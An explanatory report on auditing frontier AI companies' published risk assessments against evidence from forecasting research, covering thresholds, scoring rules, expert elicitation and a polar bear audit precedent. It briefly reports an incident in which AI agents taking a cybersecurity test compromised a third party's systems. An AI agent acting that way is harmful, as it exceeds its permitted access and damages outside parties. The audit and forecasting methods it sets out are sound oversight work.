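# Auditing frontier AI risk assessments against evidence-based forecasting practice

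## What AI companies publish about risk, and the forecasts it contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models publish documents about the harm the models could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without human direction. Most of that harm has not happened, so the documents rest on predictions. Psychologists and statisticians have spent decades finding out which ways of making predictions work, and their findings can be used to check a company's predictions about its own model. In a forecasting audit, an auditor rates how forecasters arrived at a prediction against each principle that the research supports.

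### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on catastrophic risk, setting out which dangers it will test future models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards.

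OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through a known route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches Critical if it would open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards while the model is still in development. In biology, High means giving real help to a novice who wants to make a known threat, while Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI was still applying these definitions in September 2026, though it had promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August.

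Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and asking what minimum set of abilities a model would need to get there. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, under which a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when its help to actors with low to medium resources results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a probability multiplied by a magnitude, so Google DeepMind has to make a forecast to judge whether a model has reached this level.

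Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems, and a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, were most concerned that the new version no longer implies that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Published risk assessments partly replace that implied commitment, so their quality matters more.

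To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a company runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do in a dangerous domain. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a warning level set in advance. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold, the panel also reviews a report on the safeguards. The panel then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

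### Documents about particular models and risks

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers topics from the protection of teenagers to the threshold findings, which were Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Outsiders got the card on release day, after OpenAI had made the decision it documents.

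A risk report rates the catastrophic risk from all of a company's models and safeguards together, whereas a system card covers one release. Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months. Each covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks could add significant risk, and gives the company's reasons for proceeding. Anthropic had already found limits to reporting only whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

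Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier company to explain its decisions to proceed in a structured way. Its risk reports are also the longest, so many of the examples in an audit come from them. Publishing reasoning also exposes mistakes, so the number of examples is not evidence that Anthropic's practice is worse. Companies that publish only their conclusions may have reasoned no better.

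A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The form comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI wants another team member to look for holes in the finished document, assess the risk independently and write a dissenting report. The training team would have to respond, and any one of the senior reviewers could veto the run.

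Risk cards are older than most of these and start from the harm instead of the model. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed short standard records, one per risk, that anyone could write, edit and reuse. It distinguished hazards, harms and risks. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a bottle of bleach, and the harm is the burn it could cause. The risk is the likelihood of someone being burned, combined with the severity of the burn.

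A card has to name the risk, give evidence or a realistic scenario for it, place it in existing lists of harms, identify who suffers and how, set out what must happen first, and include sample exchanges with a model. Derczynski and colleagues intended the cards for auditors checking a model before a purchase, testers looking for ideas and policymakers setting minimum standards. Their requirements leave out likelihood, although their own definition uses it to distinguish a risk from a hazard. A card therefore contains a conditional prediction (if these things happen, these people will suffer this harm), and its user has to judge how often those things happen.

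All of these documents contain forecasts. The last column of the table puts a typical one into plain words.

| Document | When it appears | Decision it informs | A forecast it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before the models it covers | Which safeguards a given ability calls for | Models below the threshold will add little severe harm |
| System card | With a new model | Whether and how to release that model | The safeguards will hold against people who want to misuse it |
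| Risk report | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Whether to carry on with the whole range of models | Catastrophe from any of them will remain unlikely |
| Safety case | Before a training run or a use | Whether the run or use may go ahead | The system will not cause serious harm under the stated conditions |
| Risk card | When someone documents a risk | Whether a model suits a given use, and what to test | If the listed conditions occur, the listed people will suffer the harm |

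### What "below the threshold" takes for granted

The most common finding in these documents is that a model is below the threshold and may therefore be released. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI used four tests for the Critical level in biology. No score crossed its cutoff, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. In one test, the model had to predict how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would package. The rank correlation between its predictions and the laboratory results was 0.528, below the cutoff of 0.600.

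It is a long way from 0.528 to "this model can go out without Critical safeguards", and at least four predictions fill the gap.

One assumption is that the testers got the best out of the model. A user with more time, better software or a better prompt may get more. OpenAI regards a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It tries to allow for this, for instance by testing a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model, which is also a forecast.

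The score also has to track the ability that matters. OpenAI treats the virus-shell task as a proxy for some of the skills needed to design a pathogen, but nobody has observed models that score 0.5 failing to design one and models that score 0.7 succeeding. The warning lines are also matters of judgement. For the other three tests, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described setting each line as difficult.

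The argument also requires that low ability means little harm, which depends on the threat model, the company's account of who might do what with the system. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm, so it sets no threshold and runs no test for a path that nobody has thought of. The effect also depends on the attackers. A fairly weak model could make a large difference if many of them are only just short of what they need, while a strong one might make very little difference if they lack money or laboratory space.

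Last, all of this has to stay true until the next test, even as people find better prompts and build better tools around a model after its release. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for how much a model might grow between tests. In its 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in one domain had not been good enough to establish that margin, that it could not make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques, and that it had relied on observation and "rough predictions" instead. The same update lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

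Doubts about the individual predictions add up. If a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in each of the four predictions and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and in practice the predictions are probably not independent, since a team that is careful about one is likely to be careful about the others. If one prediction fails, harm does not necessarily follow, but the company's stated reason for expecting no harm no longer holds.

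### Measurement, forecast and decision

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before Astra's release, contains a measurement, a forecast and a decision. The measurement is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's belief that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" is at least partly a forecast. The decision is to release Astra soon, while limiting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers.

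Measurements, forecasts and decisions can each go wrong in different ways, and an audit of forecasts covers only the forecasts. Rerunning a test will expose a bad measurement. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because someone had misconfigured the evaluation. Checking a forecast means waiting to see what happens. A decision depends on what people value as well as on the forecast, so two boards that agree on a 1 per cent chance of disaster can disagree about whether the benefits justify it without either making a forecasting error.

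The companies' wording often combines an estimate with a value judgement. "Sufficiently minimize", for example, covers both how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place and how likely is too likely. An auditor has to separate the two and can rate only the estimate.

Threshold labels need the same care. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because its results passed the cutoffs on three of four tests, and accepts that laboratory studies may change the conclusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May to explain how the company meets new legal duties, describes treating models as over a threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. "High" in such a case records a decision to be careful, so the label would not be a failed prediction if no novice ever built a weapon with Astra's help.

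OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concludes that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical cybersecurity abilities. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that it had them. Unlike the September statement, the August conclusion could hardly turn out wrong, because "cannot rule out" fits a probability of 5 per cent as well as one of 60.

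Companies also publish claims that resemble forecasts but are not. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems. Later tests can support this claim, but no future event will settle it.

### Four terms from forecasting

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For example, if a family asks a builder whether their new kitchen will be ready by 1 June, and the builder finished 6 of the last 20 kitchens on time, the base rate is 30 per cent. Choosing the reference class takes judgement, since this builder's kitchens and all kitchens in old houses may give quite different rates.

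Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated builder gives a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time for each of a hundred jobs, about seventy will finish on time. A single kitchen can't show whether the builder is well calibrated. Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. For a kitchen, they might require that the water runs, the power is on and every cupboard door is up by midnight on 1 June. Without such rules, the builder and the family could disagree about whether a kitchen with no taps counts as finished, and both could claim to have been right.

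Frontier AI makes some forecasting practices harder to apply, such as choosing a reference class. OpenAI defines its Critical level in terms of threats with no ready precedent, so they have no obvious reference class, while its High level concerns known kinds of attack, for which past cases exist.

Companies have more control over resolution criteria, but these also differ between documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) presents as applying relevant parts of the same approach, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If an attack killed 200 people and did little other damage, a forecast of "severe harm" would be true only under the second document.

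## Which forecasting practices have evidence behind them

The standard for a forecasting audit comes from two lines of research. In one, researchers compared methods of predicting things like sales, building costs and election results. In the other, psychologists collected probabilities for political events from large numbers of people and later checked whose were accurate. The two agree on much, but some of the practices they recommend are supported by dozens of experiments and others only by the opinion of experienced forecasters. An auditor should know which support a practice has before marking a company down for ignoring it.

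### Armstrong's principles and the Golden Rule

*Standards and Practices for Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2001) lists 139 principles for use in audits, most of them from *Principles of Forecasting*, a handbook Armstrong edited. He argued that a manager who receives a forecast often cannot tell whether it is right, but can find out whether the process behind it was reasonable. Someone reading a company's risk report is in much the same position.

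Armstrong stated when each principle applies and how strong the evidence for it is. He rated the evidence as strong for 29 of the 139 principles. For 60 he cited only "common sense" (he found it hard to imagine things being otherwise) or "received wisdom" (the vast majority of experts agree). A few studies or some indirect evidence support the rest.

Several of the 29 practices apply directly to risk assessments. Forecasters do better when they use structured methods, with detailed steps that someone else could repeat. They also do better when they split a problem into parts and when they combine at least five forecasts. Writing down why a forecast might be wrong reduces overconfidence but does not remove it (16 studies). Frequent, explicit feedback on accuracy also reduces overconfidence (five studies). Ordinary group meetings are a poor way to judge uncertainty because groups tend to be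 overconfident (six studies).

The advice to disclose methods fully, by contrast, rests on received wisdom, as does the advice to review past forecasts formally. Armstrong cited only common sense for giving a range with a forecast and for keeping forecasting separate from politics. An auditor will still want to ask about all four practices. Without disclosure, an auditor has nothing to rate, as Armstrong found when US government researchers refused to give him the data behind their polar bear forecasts. But a company that does not disclose its methods has made its forecast hard to check, which is a different fault from using a method that experiments have shown to be inaccurate.

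*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) later offered a shorter checklist of 28 guidelines, all derived from the rule that forecasts should be conservative. A conservative forecast is one that is consistent with what people already know about the situation and about forecasting methods. It can therefore be a high forecast, and predicting a small change breaks the rule when known causes point to a large one.

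They found 105 papers with experimental comparisons, of which 102 supported the guidelines. Seven guidelines had no evidence at all. For the rest, following a guideline reduced error by 31 per cent on average, but the largest effects tend to come from the fewest papers:

| Guideline | Average reduction in error | Papers that measured the size |
|---|---|---|
| Use structured analogies | 57% | 3 |
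| Avoid unaided judgement | 45% | 1 |
| Split the problem into parts | 35% | 9 |
| Combine independent forecasts from several judges | 15% | 10 |
| Write down reasons against the forecast | 8% | 1 |

The 15 per cent for combining judges is therefore a safer figure than the 57 per cent for analogies. Armstrong and his co-authors also wrote some of the papers they counted. In reply to critics, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) reported that violating a single guideline increased error by 44 per cent, but this is nearly the same finding in reverse. If following a guideline reduces the error from 100 to 69, ignoring it raises the error from 69 to 100, an increase of about 45 per cent.

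Some critics accepted most of the guidelines but questioned how widely they apply. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015) describes the rule as aimed at the "average" situation. *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* calls for more work on how well the guidelines suit forecasts expressed as probabilities and ranges. This matters for AI companies because their risk forecasts are mostly about probabilities, while much of the Golden Rule evidence concerns quantities such as sales or costs.

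### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70 per cent is neither right nor wrong by itself, so researchers need a way to score a set of them. The usual one goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N forecasts, where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, and it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which average 0.18. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better. Nearly all the error comes from the 0.7, and if the second event had happened too, the score would have been about 0.05.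 Three forecasts are therefore far too few to judge anyone by.

For rare events, a Brier score of 0.25 is much too easy a benchmark. Suppose an accident happens in one of every hundred comparable periods. Someone who always forecasts 0 per cent scores 0.0100, and someone who always gives the correct 1 per cent scores 0.0099. The Brier score barely separates them, although only the second forecast gives any reason to buy insurance. A logarithmic score does separate them, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Anyone who forecasts 0 per cent therefore gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

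Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a forecaster who gives the base rate for every case will be well calibrated without ever distinguishing dangerous cases from safe ones.

### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for about twenty years and reported on some 27,000 of their forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

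Tetlock's book is best known for comparing experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, a stand-in for random guessing. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* says the average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Tetlock thinks reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. He Summarizes the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), where he says specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or base rates over one, three and five years. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the major finding was how overconfident the experts were. An auditor should therefore compare an expert's forecast with a simple rule's before giving it extra weight for the expert's credentials.

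Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years. About 2,200 people took part in the first year and 1,600 in the second, and the two years covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers assigned most participants to experimental conditions at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the conditions' effects.

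Some participants took a 45-minute probability course that taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some participants worked alone, while others worked in online teams where they could share news and criticise each other's reasons. The 60 best performers of the first year, whom the researchers called superforecasters, spent the second year in teams of their own. The table gives average second-year scores by how long a question had been open. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, its scores are exactly double those on the scale above.

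| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8 per cent. Joining a team reduced it by 18 per cent without training and 28 per cent with training. The true effect of training may be a little larger, because some of the "untrained" group had taken a different course the year before. The project repeated the comparison for two more years, and over all four years trained people scored 6 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones, a small gain from less than an hour of training.

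The superforecasters' error was about half that of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random, though. Its members had already done well, worked with others who had too, and made 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and the table does not show how much each of these contributed. Luck does not explain the result, since lucky people would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reported that the top group defied that expectation two years running. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the participants, also found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and higher among people who were more open-minded and knew more about politics.

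The success of teams can be reconciled fairly easily with Armstrong's warning about meetings. The project's teams worked in writing over weeks and were taught how to question each other's evidence, unlike a few colleagues meeting around a table with their manager. The scores above are also for individuals, so they show that discussion made team members more accurate, but not that the average forecast of a group that had discussed the question would beat that of the same number of people who had not.

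The project's best algorithm for combining its thousands of forecasts gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and then moved the combined figure further from 50 per cent. The reason for the last step is that if ten people each hold a different piece of evidence and each say 70 per cent, someone who had all ten pieces would be surer than that. One simple version squares the odds, so that 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. The same rule would turn 5 per cent into 0.3 per cent, which could understate a real danger if the ten people had all read the same report. Mellers and colleagues credit the algorithms with reducing error but give no figure. For combining forecasts in general, Armstrong found that error fell by an average of 12.5 per cent across 30 comparisons.

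### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. For example, a company might ask five experts how likely it is that someone will publish a way to bypass a new model's safeguards within six months of release, then combine their estimates.

In the Delphi technique, experts make forecasts without meeting. A facilitator asks each of them for a probability and their reasons, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks again. For example, five experts might first answer 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent. The expert who answered 60 explains that the same trick worked on the last three models, which the others did not know. After reading the summary, the experts answer 20, 20, 25, 30 and 50. When the answers stop changing, the facilitator reports the median, here 25 per cent. In a meeting, the expert who knew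 about the earlier models might have kept quiet after hearing a senior colleague say 10.

The evidence for Delphi is favourable but limited. Armstrong and colleagues cite a review in which it did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one and made no difference in two. Armstrong's 2001 list mentions four studies in which extra rounds improved accuracy. In a more recent test, Delphi groups forecast the outcomes of two government programmes with 27 per cent less error than experts using unaided judgement.

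The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues developed, lets the experts talk. Each expert studies the question alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. Starting with the extremes makes people consider both before they settle on a number. The facilitator shows the answers without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and any differences in how they understood the question. They do not have to agree. Each then makes a second estimate in private, and the facilitator averages these. Burgman's group tested the protocol in the same IARPA tournament and reported that second estimates tended to be better than first ones. Some of that improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

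Both procedures usually treat the experts as equals. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to weight them by performance. His method works with quantities, so the company would ask how many days will pass before someone publishes a way round the safeguards. It has five steps:

1. The facilitator adds test questions from the same field, often ten or more, whose answers the facilitator knows and the experts do not.
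2. For every question, each expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value with even odds on either side, and a high value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.
3. The facilitator checks the ranges against the true answers. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about 18 times. An expert who manages only 9 is badly overconfident.
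4. The facilitator multiplies a score for calibration by a score for how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can do well by giving enormous ranges.
5. The product is the expert's weight in the combined answer. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 professional studies that had used the method. They set the weights with some of the test questions and checked them on the others. On a measure that combines calibration and precision, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted answers were much more precise but somewhat less well calibrated. The check covers only the test questions, and a person who does well on those may not do well on the question the client is paying for. This is a serious worry where the field is new and good test questions are scarce.

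### Reference-class forecasting

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that planners make forecasting errors because they rely on the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, turned their advice into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable past projects, finds out how far their costs or completion times differed from the plan, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

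An early use of reference class forecasting was the 2004 cost forecast for Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2. The base estimate was £255 million. Half of comparable rail projects had exceeded their budgets by at least 40 per cent, and a fifth by at least 57 per cent. The city therefore needed about £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and about £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. The line that opened in 2014 cost far more than planned, but it combined parts of two planned routes, so its cost is not a clean test of the forecast.

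There is good evidence that forecasters need this kind of correction. Flyvbjerg found that planners of 62 large rail projects overestimated first-year demand by a median of 96 per cent. There is less evidence that the correction works, and most of it comes from related methods. One is structured analogies, in which experts list similar past cases, rate how similar they are and report how each turned out. Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment in which experts forecast the outcomes of eight conflicts, including takeover battles and threats of war. Experts using unaided judgement did little better than chance. With structured analogies, errors were 25 per cent lower than with guessing, and 39 per cent lower when the expert could think of at least two analogies.

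In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, trained participants ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes had a statistically reliable link to better scores. But the participants chose when to use them, so better forecasters may simply have used them more.

The choice of reference class can determine the base rate. In their study of nuclear weapons, Tetlock and colleagues asked about states and groups that might plausibly acquire them, and counted 5 changes in 42 questions over 25 years, a base rate of 12 per cent. They point out that adding countries like Iceland and Fiji would have lowered the rate. With 200 countries in each of the two rounds of questions, the same five changes would have given a rate of a little over 1 per cent. An auditor should scrutinize any reference class that a company has filled with cases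 where the event was very unlikely.

A base rate also applies to a specific length of time. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1 per cent risk in each six months therefore comes to about 18 per cent over ten years. People tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, so a company that reports a small risk every six months should also give the longer-term figure.

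A forecast based on a sensible base rate will sometimes score badly. In one tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score, slightly worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. An auditor therefore rates the forecaster's process, because neither one accident after a low forecast nor a quiet year shows how well the forecaster worked.

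### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this research concerns questions that resolve within months or a few years. Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average. Even within that span, accuracy depended heavily on how soon a question would close. Untrained people forecasting in a question's last week were about as accurate as superforecasters in its first week. Participants who claimed 100 per cent certainty soon after a question opened were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

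There is much less evidence on longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups to make forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last outcomes were known in 2022. On the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 on that topic and other forecasters scored 0.057. Always giving the overall base rate would have scored about 0.08. On changes to national borders, specialists did no better than the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. So people can have some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, but expertise helped on only one of the two topics.

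Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these results. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had little time to think. Answers had to be multiples of 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of them were zero. A study like this cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, and that kind of difference matters for a catastrophe. Older forecasts are also of little help. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined past long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score.

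Feedback has a similar limit. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are well calibrated, and they get quick, clear and repeated feedback on whether they were right. An AI company cannot get such feedback about catastrophes, but it can get it about the shorter-term predictions on which its conclusions depend, such as whether a safeguard will survive its first six months in public use. The research applies most directly to these predictions because they are close to the questions that the tournaments tested.

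### Twelve audit questions

In the table, "strong" and "some" describe the evidence that a practice improves accuracy or calibration. "Opinion" means the case for the practice rests on common sense or expert agreement.

| Group | Audit question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structured methods | 1. Did the forecasters follow a written procedure that others could repeat? | Strong |
| | 2. Did they split the forecast into parts and estimate each one? | Strong |
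| | 3. Did several people, preferably five or more, forecast separately before a fixed rule combined their answers? | Strong for combining, some for fixing the rule first |
| | 4. Did they write down why the forecast might be wrong? | Strong |
| | 5. Did people with nothing to gain from the answer make or check the forecast? | Opinion, though bias in interested forecasts is well documented |
| Base rates | 6. Did the forecasters name a reference class and give its base rate? | Some |
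| | 7. Did they justify the choice of class and any departure from its base rate? | Some |
| Recorded predictions | 8. Did they state a probability or range, and the period it covers? | Opinion, but scoring requires it |
| | 9. Did they fix resolution criteria in advance? | Opinion, but scoring requires it |
| | 10. Did they disclose enough of their data and methods for an outsider to check the work? | Opinion |
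| Feedback | 11. Did they score their earlier forecasts and show the forecasters the results? | Strong |
| | 12. Did they review large errors and record what they changed as a result? | Opinion |

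## Setting up the audit: the auditor, the access and the rating sheet

An auditor can apply the twelve questions to any forecast. Other people will trust the ratings only if they know who the auditor was, how much the auditor could see, and whether a second person would have rated the same document the same way.

An audit of polar bear forecasts provides a detailed precedent. In 2007 the US government was deciding whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species. Polar bears were not scarce, so the case for listing depended on forecasts of how they would fare as Arctic sea ice shrank. The US Geological Survey (USGS), a government science agency, produced nine reports to inform the decision. In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008) audited the two they thought most strongly supported listing.

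### The polar bear audit

One report, by Steven Amstrup and two colleagues, covered polar bears worldwide. The other, by Christine Hunter and five colleagues, covered those in the Southern Beaufort Sea. The forecasts ran for 45, 75 and 100 years from 2000.

The auditors read both reports and separately rated them against Armstrong's principles, which by then numbered 140. The scale ran from −2, for a principle the report contravened, to +2, for one it properly applied. They set aside the principles they agreed were irrelevant, 24 for the Amstrup report and 35 for the Hunter report. Then they compared ratings and discussed their differences in up to three rounds, moving a rating towards 0 when they had trouble agreeing.

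| Rating | Amstrup report | Hunter report |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly contravened | 41 | 61 |
| Apparently contravened | 32 | 19 |
| Not enough information to rate | 26 | 15 |
| Properly applied | 17 | 10 |
| All relevant principles | 116 | 105 |

By this count, the Amstrup report properly applied 15 per cent of the relevant principles and the Hunter report 10 per cent. Together, the reports clearly contravened 46 per cent and apparently contravened another 23 per cent. The auditors called the forecasts "unscientific and inconsequential to decision makers".

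Some of their specific criticisms are more useful than the totals, because anyone can check them against the reports without first accepting 140 principles. Amstrup's summary predicted the loss of two-thirds of the world's polar bears by the middle of the century, but one of the models in the same report gave a decline of 17 per cent by 2050, or 22 per cent with the lowest ice forecast. The auditors thought the two-thirds figure came from a second model, which gave probabilities for five outcomes from "larger" to "extinct", but they found no clear way to get two-thirds from those probabilities. The forecasts also relied on the judgement of a single polar bear expert. Hunter's team used only five years of data to estimate how ice-free days affect the bears.

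The percentages are less reliable, because they depend on how the auditors treated the principles they could not rate. In a draft from December 2007, Armstrong and colleagues reported that the Amstrup report violated 73 of the 90 principles they could rate, which is 81 per cent. The published table has the same 73 violations out of 116 relevant principles, which is 63 per cent. If Amstrup's team had followed all 26 unrated principles, its score for proper application would have been 37 per cent instead of 15.

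Counting contraventions by principle also counts some faults more than once. The auditors recorded two contraventions in the Amstrup report for consulting too few experts and nine more under the heading of combining forecasts, so the decision to rely on one expert largely explains 11 of the 73. A few ratings are also hard to reconcile with each other. For example, the auditors credited the report with "complete, simple, and clear explanations of methods", yet said they had too little information to rate whether it fully disclosed its methods.

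### The client and the rebuttal

The State of Alaska, which opposed the listing, hired the auditors in late September 2007 and paid them $9,998 to assess the forecasts. They disclosed this in the published paper and said they did the later work without funding. Armstrong testified at a Senate hearing in January 2008. INFORMS (2008), the society that publishes the journal, issued a press release on 8 May calling the government research "critically flawed". The court-ordered deadline for the decision was a week later, and the government still listed the bear.

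The auditors had sent their draft to the government scientists in November 2007 and asked for corrections and missing information. Amstrup replied three days later that they all declined to comment in advance, but that the journal could use any of them as referees. After publication, Amstrup, Caswell, DeWeaver and colleagues (2009) responded with *Rebuttal of "Polar Bear Population Forecasts"*, which rejected every claim in the audit as mistaken or misleading.

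The government scientists' longest-running dispute with the auditors was over climate models. The auditors had called it an error to assume that these models can forecast summer sea ice, largely because Green and Armstrong had audited climate modellers in 2007 and found that they followed 13 per cent of the relevant principles. The government scientists offered evidence that the models are useful for forecasting the climate and pointed out that governments and companies rely on them. In their rebuttal, which Hot Topic's blog post *Bear necessities* quotes at length, the scientists also complained that the auditors seemed to deny human-caused warming "despite the laws of physics". The scientists were right, because a low score on a checklist is weak evidence against a model built on well-tested physics. The auditors should have compared the models' output with observed temperatures and ice.

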